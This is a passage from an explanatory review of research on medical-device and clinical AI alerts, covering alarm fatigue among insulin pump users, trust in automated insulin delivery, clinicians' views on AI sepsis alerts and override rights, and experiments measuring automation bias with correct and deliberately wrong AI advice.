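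The 36% figure for ignoring alerts represents 187 of 515 AID users. (The article's text gives 258, which does not match its table or percentage.) Everett and colleagues connect it with alarm fatigue, which is one explanation. But AID users, unlike CGM-only users, also have reason to ignore some alerts because the pump may already be dealing with the problem. A 28-year-old woman interviewed for *User experiences during the transition to calibration-free sensors with remote monitoring* (Sehgal, De Bock and colleagues, 2023) gave this reason, saying she knew that "the closed loop system is going to handle this high".

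Her reasoning holds for a moderate high after a meal. It fails if the insulin is not getting through, because the pump then can't correct the high, and it is risky for an urgent low, which may need sugar. Someone who skips only the alerts for moderate highs after meals is using the device sensibly, while someone who skips every alert is in danger, yet both could truthfully tell a survey that they often ignore alerts. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask about each type of alert separately or match the answers with device records.

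Men and women reported similar numbers of alerts, but men's odds of finding them disruptive or annoying were about a third lower. The odds of ignoring alerts fell by about 3% with each additional year of age, or by a little under half over 20 years. A default setting that suits a 65-year-old man may therefore be a poor one for a 25-year-old woman, even if their devices send the same number of alerts.

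Most users still valued the alerts. Among AID users, 60% found them often or always helpful, compared with 54% of CGM-only users. On this question and on one about whether alerts are an important safety feature, the adjusted odds ratios point in the opposite direction from the raw percentages. Adjustment can cause such a reversal, but so can an error in the direction of the scale. On both questions, the adjusted difference between AID and CGM-only users was too uncertain to count as a finding, so the safest reading is that people in all three groups found alerts both useful and annoying.

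The 18% response rate remains the largest source of uncertainty. People who are fed up with alarms may have been more likely to respond because they wanted to give their views, or less likely because they were tired of the subject. The respondents were also unusually well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

### When answering an alert leads to harm

In the survey, 32% of respondents said they often or always overcorrect lows after an alert, and another 44% said they sometimes do. For highs, 18% said often or always and 50% said sometimes. Overcorrecting a high means taking too much insulin. Everett and colleagues describe overcorrecting a low as taking too little insulin, or eating instead of adjusting insulin.

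Overcorrection can harm a patient even when the warning works perfectly. Suppose a wearer is at 65 mg/dL and her glucose rises by 4 mg/dL for every gram of carbohydrate she eats. Fifteen grams would bring her to 125, but if the alarm frightens her and she eats 45 grams, she reaches 245 and the high alert sounds. She then takes a large dose of insulin, which keeps working for hours, and she is low again by the evening. A log would show that she responded promptly to three accurate alerts, even though her own overcorrections caused the second and third.

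AID could make this pattern more likely. *Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes* (Xu, Jost and colleagues, 2024) explains that Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, adjusts the insulin flow accordingly, and can give an automatic correction dose up to once an hour. By the time a low alert sounds, the pump may have been holding back insulin for a while, in which case a snack that would be right for someone on injections is too large. Once glucose climbs, the pump adds insulin, and the wearer may add more by hand. This could explain why AID users overcorrected lows more often than CGM-only users, although Everett and colleagues had no glucose or dosing records to check it. It also suggests that alerts would be better if they showed how much insulin the pump had already withheld and how much the wearer should eat. Robinson's participants asked for much the same thing when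 they said they wanted to know what to do.

The overcorrection figures may be inaccurate. Eating is the standard treatment for a low, so a definition that includes treating lows with food may have counted people who were doing what their clinic taught them. Respondents also had to judge for themselves what counted as too much. CGM users can see the high that follows a snack, and they may blame the snack when a missed insulin dose at lunch caused it.

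However often overcorrection happens, it does not cancel the benefit of AID on average. Kadiyala and colleagues pooled trials of at least eight weeks and report that these systems increased time in the target glucose range by about 10 percentage points and reduced time below it by 0.6 to 1.1 points. A minority of people could still swing from low to high and back. Giza and colleagues describe a similar reaction in their review of research on children. Families upset by alerts gave too much carbohydrate and caused a glucose peak afterwards, even when the child wore a pump linked to a sensor.

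### Trusting the algorithm and taking over from it

Wearers who don't trust an AID system keep intervening instead of letting it run. Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 15 people in New Zealand twice to find out how that trust develops. Participants were aged 7 to 65, and parents spoke for some of the children. By the first interview, they had spent at least 20 weeks using a Medtronic system with a sensor they had to calibrate by entering finger-prick results. By the second, they had spent at least four weeks with a newer sensor that needed no calibration.

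The old sensor caused many of its own alarms. Calibration could leave a wearer without readings for several hours, and the resulting alarms interrupted sleep. Seven participants said that the sensor took too long to warm up, and seven said that calibration disrupted their plans for the day. A 44-year-old woman said she had to stop in the middle of something fun or the device would keep alarming. After the switch to the new model, four of the 15 participants mentioned far fewer alarms, and six were pleased to do fewer finger-pricks. However, the number who complained that sensors failed before their seven days were up rose from seven to nine.

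Trust was already high at the first interview, when ten participants trusted the device completely and three trusted it some of the time. At the second, all 15 said they trusted the new sensor to give accurate readings, though to different degrees. A 38-year-old woman slept better because she no longer had to get her glucose perfect and stable before going to bed. The sensor may not be the only reason for these results, since participants had also gained several months of practice and a Bluetooth link to their phones. They were also a favourable group to study, since all had used a pump before, they spent about 94% of their time in automated mode, and the trial had excluded people with very high average glucose. The interviewer belonged to the trial team, which may have discouraged complaints.

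People attached conditions to their trust. A 22-year-old man trusted the system completely in ordinary life but watched it when he went hunting or hiked uphill with a pack, "the times that I know that it can't cope". Several people trusted the sensor most at night, when food and exercise do not complicate matters. These users' trust was well judged because they had learned where the device was weak and checked it there. The interviews could not show whether they would notice a fault in other situations, such as a wrong reading on a quiet night.

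Wearers also have sources of information besides the device. Xu and colleagues interviewed 20 people aged 15 to 25 who used Control-IQ and found that they combined its data with non-technological ways of tracking their condition. Earlier research had described young people relying on bodily cues and their own experience. Someone who feels fine while the screen shows 50 mg/dL has a reason to do a finger-prick before eating. Bodily cues are a weaker check for small children and for people who no longer feel their lows.

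Other people take over because they dislike giving up control. A 28-year-old woman in Sehgal's interviews said, "I hate not having control", and felt that with her experience she should be able to fine-tune her treatment better than the algorithm allowed. Robinson's participants, who talked about overrides in life-threatening situations, needed a control that stops the device at once and that a frightened person can find. An emergency stop would not have given her the finer adjustments she needed during ordinary use.

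Manufacturers have met part of her need with settings that people can adjust without leaving automated mode. According to Kadiyala and colleagues, CamAPS FX, a British system, lets the wearer set a glucose target anywhere from 80 to 200 mg/dL and has a mode that increases insulin delivery. Medtronic's 780G offers targets of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, plus a temporary target of 150 for activity, which a hunter on a hill could use. The iLet, an American system that needs only the wearer's weight to start, has three targets and no activity mode. A wearer who wants more control can therefore choose a more adjustable product, if a clinic offers it and somebody explains the difference.

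Manual intervention can help or harm. Kadiyala's review links more frequent doses by the user to more time in the target range, probably in part because people who dose often are the ones who remember their meals. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, a Sheffield study by McNally, Goodman and colleagues (2026), reviewed the records of 100 people who had started on Omnipod 5, a tubeless AID system. It found seven instances of user error, in which the wearer chose the wrong mode or dosed inappropriately. Two other people stopped using the system because of safety concerns about such errors. Wearers need a manual override when the algorithm cannot control their glucose, but each use relies on the judgement of someone who may be tired, unwell or have low blood glucose.

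### Parents and children

For a child with diabetes, the person who answers the alert is often a parent in another room or at work. Giza and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of children, adolescents and their caregivers. Parents and young people valued alarms mainly for protecting against low glucose, and caregivers, teachers and school nurses found that alarms made glucose easier to manage at school. Even studies that recorded alarm fatigue often found that families felt better with the device overall.

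In an anonymous survey described in the same review, about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted that they did not respond when the alarms went off repeatedly. Few parents would want to admit this, so the true share may be higher. In one study, about 40% of parents said the CGM made them nervous. Sleep also suffers, and in the only study specifically on parents' sleep, 60% had alarm fatigue.

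Embarrassment gives adolescents another reason to silence a device, because an alarm in a classroom lets everyone present know that its wearer has diabetes. For those whose glucose is often high, each alert can also feel like a reminder of failure. Sehgal and colleagues cite research in which some young people disconnected all their alarms when they went out with friends. This is understandable, but it comes at a bad time, because a party may involve alcohol, dancing and irregular meals, which all make glucose harder to predict. Vibration or a message to a watch would reduce the embarrassment more than a higher alert limit, because the problem is the alarm's noise and timing rather than its accuracy.

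Remote monitoring lets a parent see a child's glucose on a phone, so a second person can respond. In Sehgal's study, children and adolescents used it more than adults did, and families who used it felt safer. One mother had set an alert to sound before her 12-year-old daughter's glucose went high, and suspected the girl ignored it at school. A parent who can see the reading can call the child or the school. But sending every alert to two people doubles the number of interruptions, and each person may assume the other has dealt with it.

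### Why people stop using the devices

Some users give up the device because of its alerts. Giza and colleagues call alarm fatigue the most common cause of stopping, and several of the studies in their review support a strong link. In a study of 85 children and adolescents, it was the main reason for giving up a CGM. In another study, half of former CGM users said they stopped because of too many alarms. Among children using AID, 40% reported alarms as a problem, making alarms the third most common complaint.

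The evidence is too uneven to show that alarms are the leading reason people stop using their technology in every setting. Across the studies in the review, between 0% and 60% of people had alarm fatigue, and between 12% and 62% stopped using their technology. Some researchers used the proportion who stopped as an indirect measure of alarm fatigue. That measure counts people who stopped because of cost, skin reactions or discomfort as if they had stopped because of alarms, and it makes the link between alarms and stopping true by definition.

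Calibration was another major reason people stopped using early AID systems. Studies cited by Sehgal and colleagues found that up to 35% of adults stopped within a year when their sensors needed calibration. In one of these studies, calibration problems contributed to the decision for 60% of those who stopped. People who kept their early systems often left the automation switched off. Kadiyala and colleagues report that, outside trials, users of the first-generation 670G spent 63 to 90% of their time in automated mode, compared with 90 to 99% for later systems. They attribute the lower figure to usability problems.

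Recent users seem more willing to keep using these systems than users of the early ones were. In Sheffield, nine of the 100 people who started on Omnipod 5 stopped within 12 months. Three stopped out of personal preference, two because of the concerns about user error, and one each because of connection problems, pregnancy, a skin reaction and a move abroad. Most of the others spent nearly all their time in automated mode. McNally and colleagues chose the 100 at random from the 377 eligible people at their clinic and did not exclude anyone for poor glucose control, so the participants' enthusiasm is a less likely explanation for the low dropout than it would be in a trial. Nearly all wore a Dexcom G6, which needs no routine calibration. Better sensors probably account for part of the improvement over the early systems, but the people, clinics and pumps differed too.

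Alarms are not among the nine reasons for stopping in Sheffield, and the notes record alarm fatigue in only four of the 100 people. That figure can't be compared directly with the 36% of AID users in Los Angeles who often or always ignored alerts, because the two teams measured different things. Respondents to Everett's survey had to answer a direct question about alerts, whereas alarm fatigue entered the Sheffield records only if the wearer mentioned it at an appointment and the clinician wrote it down. "Personal preference" could also include being tired of the noise.

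Researchers are least likely to reach people who stopped using a device because of its alarms, although these people could say the most about the problem. Everett and colleagues excluded 38 respondents because they used no diabetes technology, and some of them may have given it up because of the alerts. Sehgal's participants were all still wearing their systems at the second interview. A clinic could fill this gap cheaply by asking each person who returns a device which alerts they received in the last month, which ones they had stopped answering, and whether anyone had offered to change the settings.

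## What clinicians say: interviews and tests of mock alerts

Clinicians receive alerts about someone else, usually with colleagues nearby, and are responsible for what happens next, whereas people who wear a device deal with its alerts themselves, often alone. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 and interviewed 11. Thirty-nine of the 57 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments. Only 22 had used AI in their clinical work, so many of the answers describe what people expected of such tools.

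### Less trust for sicker patients

The Emory team asked whether respondents would trust an AI recommendation for four kinds of patient. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% said they would trust it somewhat or strongly. This fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an undiagnosed emergency patient. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. The difference between stable patients and the other three groups was statistically significant, but the differences among those three were not.

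Darla and colleagues suggest testing a gradual approach, in which hospitals introduce AI tools for less urgent problems and extend them as staff gain confidence. Staff usually have more time to correct a mistake about a stable patient. But sepsis and sudden deterioration are rarer among stable patients, so a tool that sends alerts will have a lower PPV for them, and staff may form their first impression of it from a run of false alerts.

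Clinicians can also trust a tool but have little use for it. Three physicians and two advanced practice providers (a group that includes nurse practitioners) worked through the case of a 54-year-old man in septic shock. They saw little need for AI in choosing the first fluids or the antibiotics for an uncomplicated infection, since hospitals already have protocols for those decisions. They were more open to help with later fluids, steroids and drugs to raise blood pressure, provided they could trust the data. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that clinicians may most want AI advice on hard decisions, where they also trust it least.

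Of the survey respondents, 79% agreed that overreliance puts patients at risk. One intensive-care physician feared that people would treat what AI says "as golden" without knowing how its developers had trained it. The survey question was about clinicians in general, and nobody measured whether the respondents themselves relied too much on such tools.

All 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important, though they didn't have to give anything up to say so. When they rated what matters in introducing a tool, not disrupting their work scored highest, at 4.47 out of 5. These two wishes can conflict, because a busy clinician has to stop to read an explanation.

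### Three pairs of mock alerts

The 11 interviewees also compared mock alerts from the PRECISE trial. In that trial, an algorithm identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive if they receive a balanced salt solution instead of ordinary saline, and an alert prompts the clinician to change the order. Darla's team showed the interviewees two versions of this alert at a time.

| Feature in question | Version A | Version B | Preference |
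|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the order | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons | The software has already changed the order, and the clinician must cancel the change by hand | 10 of 11 chose A |
| Evidence | A brief message | A message with the reasons and a link to the study | 7 of 11 chose B, and 2 wanted a brief message with a link |
| Mention of AI | The message credits an AI algorithm | The message gives the same advice with clinical reasons and does not mention AI | 8 of 11 chose B |

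Darla and colleagues call the version with buttons "opt-in" and the automatic change "opt-out". The result shows that clinicians did not want software to change an order before they had agreed. It does not show that they want alerts they have to look for, because the opt-in version still put an alert in front of them.

The tests cannot isolate the effect of any single design feature, because the two versions in each pair differed in several ways. In the first pair, both the wording and the default changed. Someone who chose the buttons may have objected to the automatic change, to the blunt announcement that the software had ordered a different fluid, or to the work of cancelling it. In the third pair, the version without AI also gave clinical reasons, so people who chose it may have liked the reasons and not cared about the missing label. To separate these effects, researchers would need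 to test versions that differ in only one feature, or test every combination of the features.

Everyone also saw the pairs in the same sequence. A clinician who has just seen software change a clinical order by itself may react more sharply to the words "AI algorithm" a minute later. Randomizing the sequence would spread this effect evenly across the comparisons.

With 11 people, chance alone can produce a sizeable majority. If everyone chose at random, one version or the other would win by at least 8 to 3 about 23% of the time, and by at least 10 to 1 about 1% of the time. Of the three preferences, only the one for control over the order is hard to explain by chance. Several members of the team also work on the PRECISE trial, which may have affected how they presented the alerts.

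Some interviewees explained why they disliked the AI label. An intensive-care physician who does AI research said people were "getting burnt out by the term", and a nurse thought that seeing it on every recommendation could cause distrust. But leaving it out is hard to reconcile with the demand for transparency, because a clinician who doesn't know that a trained model produced the advice has no reason to ask whether the model suits the patient.

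### What people prefer and what works

Clinicians may not prefer the design that helps patients most, which Darla and colleagues call the "preference-effectiveness paradox". Suppose an alert recommends 100 changes of fluid, 90 of them right, and staff have time to consider only half. They judge those correctly and leave the rest alone. If staff must press a button to make each change, 45 patients get a change they need and nobody gets a wrong one. If changes happen automatically unless staff cancel them, 90 patients get a change they need and 5 get a wrong one. The automatic version does more good overall unless a wrong change does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. It might therefore be better for a choice between two common fluids, but probably not for a dangerous drug.

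Tools that staff must choose to open can fare worse than either version. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* surveyed doctors in training in a hospital system where a sepsis alert links to a separate "advisor". Of 92 respondents, 80 knew about the alert, but only 9 of those 80 had ever used the advisor, and 23 did not know they could open it from the alert. This low use may reflect poor training as much as the design.

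Giving physicians more freedom does not always lead to better decisions. In an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), physicians who got a simple recommendation chose the best treatment more often than those who got less prescriptive advice.

### Who decides when a tool does not fit the patient

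Some clinicians also want to decide for themselves which patients a tool suits. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Both groups wanted clear limits on use but disagreed about who should enforce them. The AI experts thought it safest to lock the tool to its intended patients, either by restricting the values it accepts or by blocking predictions for anyone outside that group. Some clinicians said they could judge the limits themselves.

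The argument for a lock is that a clinician can know the patient well and still not know the model. A prediction for an unsuitable patient appears on the screen as a percentage, just like any other. Mingels and colleagues cite INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in people who have finished curative treatment. Others used it to choose a first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. One of the clinicians, who wanted to know which patients the developers had left out, said that "you lose sight of that when you're working in practice". A lock withholds only the prediction, so the clinician can still give any treatment.

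One argument for discretion is that written limits are crude. Another clinician pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 70 or 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. An age limit may also reflect only which patients the developers had data on, and a model does not suddenly stop working just past that limit. The patients outside the limits are often those about whom clinicians have the least evidence of any kind, such as pregnant women or very old people. If a tool makes no predictions for these patients, their clinicians go without help when they may need it most.

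This argument overlooks that the limit concerns the model, so a clinician's judgement of the patient is not enough to justify overriding it. If a model uses age but not fitness, its prediction for a fit 72-year-old will not reflect that fitness. The clinician can allow for this only by knowing what information the model uses and how well it performs near the limit. A lock therefore makes most sense when the tool has no basis for an answer, for instance because its training data contained no patients with that stage of cancer. For a patient slightly over an age limit, the tool could reasonably show the prediction with a note of how few similar patients the developers had data on.

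The AI experts also suggested a pop-up whenever someone used the tool outside its scope. Clinicians were divided on this too. Some expected colleagues to tire of pop-ups or ignore them, and to skip disclaimers or forget them by the time they mattered. Staff are more likely to read a pop-up that appears once a month than one that appears often. If a third of a clinic's patients are over the age limit, staff will see the pop-up at about every third use and soon close it without reading.

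Whichever method a hospital chooses, someone has to describe the device's limits. The AI experts admitted that developers often do this vaguely and lack the clinical background to say which misuses are dangerous. They wanted clinicians to help, and thought practice sessions with a prototype could show how people would misuse the device.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case that both sides could cite. A sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital reportedly prompted intravenous fluids for a patient on dialysis, whose kidneys could not be expected to clear them, and a clinician intervened. The clinician's discretion protected the patient, but a check for dialysis before the alert recommended fluids would have done so even if no clinician had intervened.

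### The right to override

A nurse practitioner in the Emory interviews said that with any supportive tool, "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". Nobody in these studies argued against that. Clinicians see the final decision as theirs and expect to take the blame if it is wrong. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians choosing drug doses with an AI tool, takes its title from that responsibility.

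Clinicians may find it hard to override a recommendation even when they have the right to. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which reports interviews about Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch system, a nurse said that emergency physicians at first feared a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat a patient and sepsis followed. The sepsis alert leaves the physician free to decide, but it also creates evidence that they were warned. Some TREWS users told Henry and colleagues of a related worry, that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even where the clinician disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment.

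Colleagues can add to the pressure. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, by Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, a junior doctor in Australia said that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams because people trust data over someone's intuition. A junior nurse who has a bad feeling about a patient with a low score may therefore find it harder to get a doctor to come.

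Clinicians also differ in how willing they are to override alerts. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. About 27% tended to trust AI too much, 41% had balanced trust and 32% resisted it. Those who resisted it had the strongest intention to override alerts and felt least safe speaking up in their teams. Intention to override was most strongly linked to alert fatigue. The survey measured what nurses said they would do, so it cannot show how many of their overrides would have been mistakes.

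### How much explanation an alert needs

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units in 2024. The researchers showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning score. The screen listed the three factors that had contributed most beside each prediction.

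Software can work out these factors in several ways, which may give different answers for the same prediction. The team used two methods on real records. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that went on to trigger the alarm, while the second method did not list it. For another patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. The predictions were correct in both cases.

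The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a reason to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff had to find out what was wrong. But three participants warned that an ambiguous factor could confuse them, and a senior doctor said they might be less certain if they saw information out of context.

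Their tolerance depended on the prediction being right, which nobody at the bedside knows when the alert arrives. Because Rahman's team showed only correct predictions, the interviews provide little evidence about how clinicians would respond to a false alert with a convincing explanation, which is when an explanation could do most harm. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations reduce error.

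Half the participants wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. They preferred trends in breathing or blood pressure to facts they already knew, such as a long hospital stay. Six wanted to see how certain the prediction was. These requests fit the Emory preference for a link to the evidence, since a clinician can read the linked study when there is time and ignore it during an emergency.

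Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen how well it performs. Junior staff may need them for longer because they are still learning to interpret the signs themselves. This is a plausible prediction, but the study did not follow participants as they got used to a new tool. Eleven of the 14 participants had used decision support without AI, and the other three still charted by hand.

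### Hard limits for a device that acts by itself

Clinicians ask for different safeguards when a device delivers treatment without waiting for them. For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland about closed-loop brain stimulation. In these systems, a device reads brain signals and adjusts its own electrical output, for example to treat Parkinson's disease or stop a seizure.

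Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm, and only three brought up formal explanation tools without prompting. They were used to treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Two said doctors often set existing stimulators by trial and error. One said that even without understanding a system, "you might at least be able to assess the consequences of using it".

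Seven of the 20 interviewees stressed clearly defined safety boundaries, to prevent stimulation that could cause harm while a patient was driving or moving around unsupervised. Several wanted hard limits that the device could not exceed, whatever its model calculated. The count includes only people who raised the subject, so the other 13 would not necessarily oppose such limits.

Clinicians can argue for using their own judgment on sepsis alerts and still want hard limits on a brain stimulator. A nurse or physician can catch a wrong sepsis alert before any drug reaches the patient. A stimulator can act within moments, at home, with no clinician watching, so the limit partly replaces the check a person would make in hospital.

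Hard limits can also leave patients undertreated. Caps on automated insulin dosing leave some wearers with high glucose, and a stimulator with a low limit might fail to control a severe tremor. Someone has to set the stimulator's limit for each patient and decide whether the patient may change it.

### What changes after months of use

The Emory and Australian participants were judging alerts they had never worked with. Users of TREWS and Sepsis Watch, who had months of experience, put less emphasis on explanations. The clinicians Henry's team interviewed did not think that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decision. The screen could show which factors had counted most, but the clinicians rarely had time to explore it.

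They had instead built their trust by watching how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patient, listening to colleagues and department heads, and asking whether the patients in the validation studies resembled their own. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the sensitivity of the alerts. When Henry's team asked what would persuade them to act before a patient had visible symptoms, some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said it would take dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. Patients can be harmed when clinicians learn this way, and a hospital could prevent some of that harm by discussing past cases with staff.

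Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians in 2019, starting four months after Duke introduced Sepsis Watch. The nurses belonged to a rapid response team and monitored the Sepsis Watch scores remotely on a tablet. When a patient was at high risk, a nurse read the chart and phoned the emergency physician. Physicians therefore received phone calls instead of pop-ups, and one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow".

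Physicians were most bothered by calls that told them nothing new. One had noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, seemed to trigger a call an hour later. If the model does give the order that much weight, its alert partly reflects what the physician already suspected. Such an alert may well be correct but useless, and the PPV does not measure usefulness.

Nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than physicians did. They had received thorough in-person training and regular data on the programme's success, while physicians heard about the programme in meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had also helped develop it, compared with one of the seven physicians. Even so, nurses often waited for more information in the chart before they felt confident enough to call, which lost some of the time gained by the early warning.

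Several physicians asked for feedback on cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. This would help them judge when to heed an alert, but feedback on the system's successes alone would encourage overreliance. They would also need to hear about its false alerts and the patients it had missed. One physician knew of at least two such patients who had gone to intensive care without any call.

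Experience seems to shift clinicians' attention from how the model works to whether an alert is timely and gives them new information. But users of working systems still insisted on making the final decision, worried about overreliance and wanted evidence from patients like theirs. However, this comparison is between different people in different hospitals, years apart, and the Emory survey asked about transparency directly, which invites agreement. Henry's participants also worked at a hospital where staff had taken to the system unusually well. Darla and colleagues propose a better test, which is to survey the same Emory clinicians again after they have used the PRECISE alert.

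### Where clinicians and patients differ

Patients and clinicians both want few alerts, in plain language, that lead to an action. An alert that reads only "high risk" doesn't tell them what to do. The patients in Robinson's focus groups wanted to know what to do next. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals' views, reports that clinicians valued predictions when a specific intervention came with them.

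Robinson's patients asked for input controls to protect them from their own errors, while the Emory clinicians worried more about data that had reached the tool from elsewhere. An emergency physician complained of "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs, and a nurse pointed out that you never know who entered the original information. Clinicians make entry errors too, so they may need the same controls even though they did not ask for them.

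Clinicians put more weight on discretion, while patients put more on protection and immediate help. This is partly due to training and partly because a nurse who doubts an alert can ask a colleague. A wearer at home may have nobody to ask, which is why patients wanted a person on the phone at any hour. The type of device also matters, because the clinicians in these studies mostly discussed software that gives advice, while many of the patients were thinking of devices that deliver insulin. When Schopp's team asked clinicians about a device that acts by itself, the clinicians wanted firm limits, much as patients did.

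Both groups include people with each of these views. Some insulin pump wearers resent losing control to an algorithm, and some clinicians want software to remind them which patients a tool excludes. The setting affects which safeguard will work. "Accept" and "Reject" buttons suit a clinician at a screen, but a wearer who is asleep or confused by low glucose cannot press them. A device used at home must therefore also respond safely when nobody answers.

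## Experiments on following and rejecting AI advice

Researchers test how often clinicians follow bad advice by using cases with known answers, because surveys and interviews cannot show this. Clinicians judge some cases alone and others with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Overreliance is the drop in accuracy when the advice is wrong, compared with the accuracy of the same or similar clinicians without advice.

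### What an experiment has to count

A study must also count the good advice that clinicians reject. Suppose a hospital adds a notice that its AI makes mistakes, and tests the notice on 100 cases, 90 with correct advice and 10 with wrong advice. With the notice, clinicians catch 3 more of the wrong recommendations, but they also reject 9 more of the correct ones and make the wrong decision in those cases. They make 6 more mistakes overall, yet the notice would look like a success in a study of only the 10 cases with wrong advice.

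*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study gave participants only correct advice, so anything that made them more trusting would have seemed beneficial.

A clinician can also agree with wrong advice without being misled by it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

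A clinician who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may also have been wrong without the AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. Across the whole trial, 477 readings were wrong without the AI and right with it.

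Pathologists ended up with the correct diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, so they can have been right without it in at most 39. The 12 switches to a wrong answer therefore make up at least 30% of the readings where the model was wrong and the pathologist was right without it. The total harm was small because the model was so rarely wrong.

### Two early results

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

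| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists less often, but even the very experienced ones got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high, which could lead to needless further tests.

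These falls overstate overreliance, though they are often quoted as a measure of it. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI. The gap therefore combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, about 20 points of their 60-point fall would be help and 40 would be harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI.

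In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine written cases of sudden breathing failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to the news service HealthDay (2023), two of the nine cases came without AI, as a baseline for how well the clinicians did alone. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without explanations.

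Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points, more than twice as much, when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not prevent the fall.

People may respond similarly to bad advice from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

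### Trials with language models and a commercial tool

Doctors now also consult large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which give a diagnosis and its reasons in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when this advice is wrong. *Trust or Verify?* describes the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

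The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

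The training did not make these physicians safe. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the 14 points again include some benefit from the sound advice.

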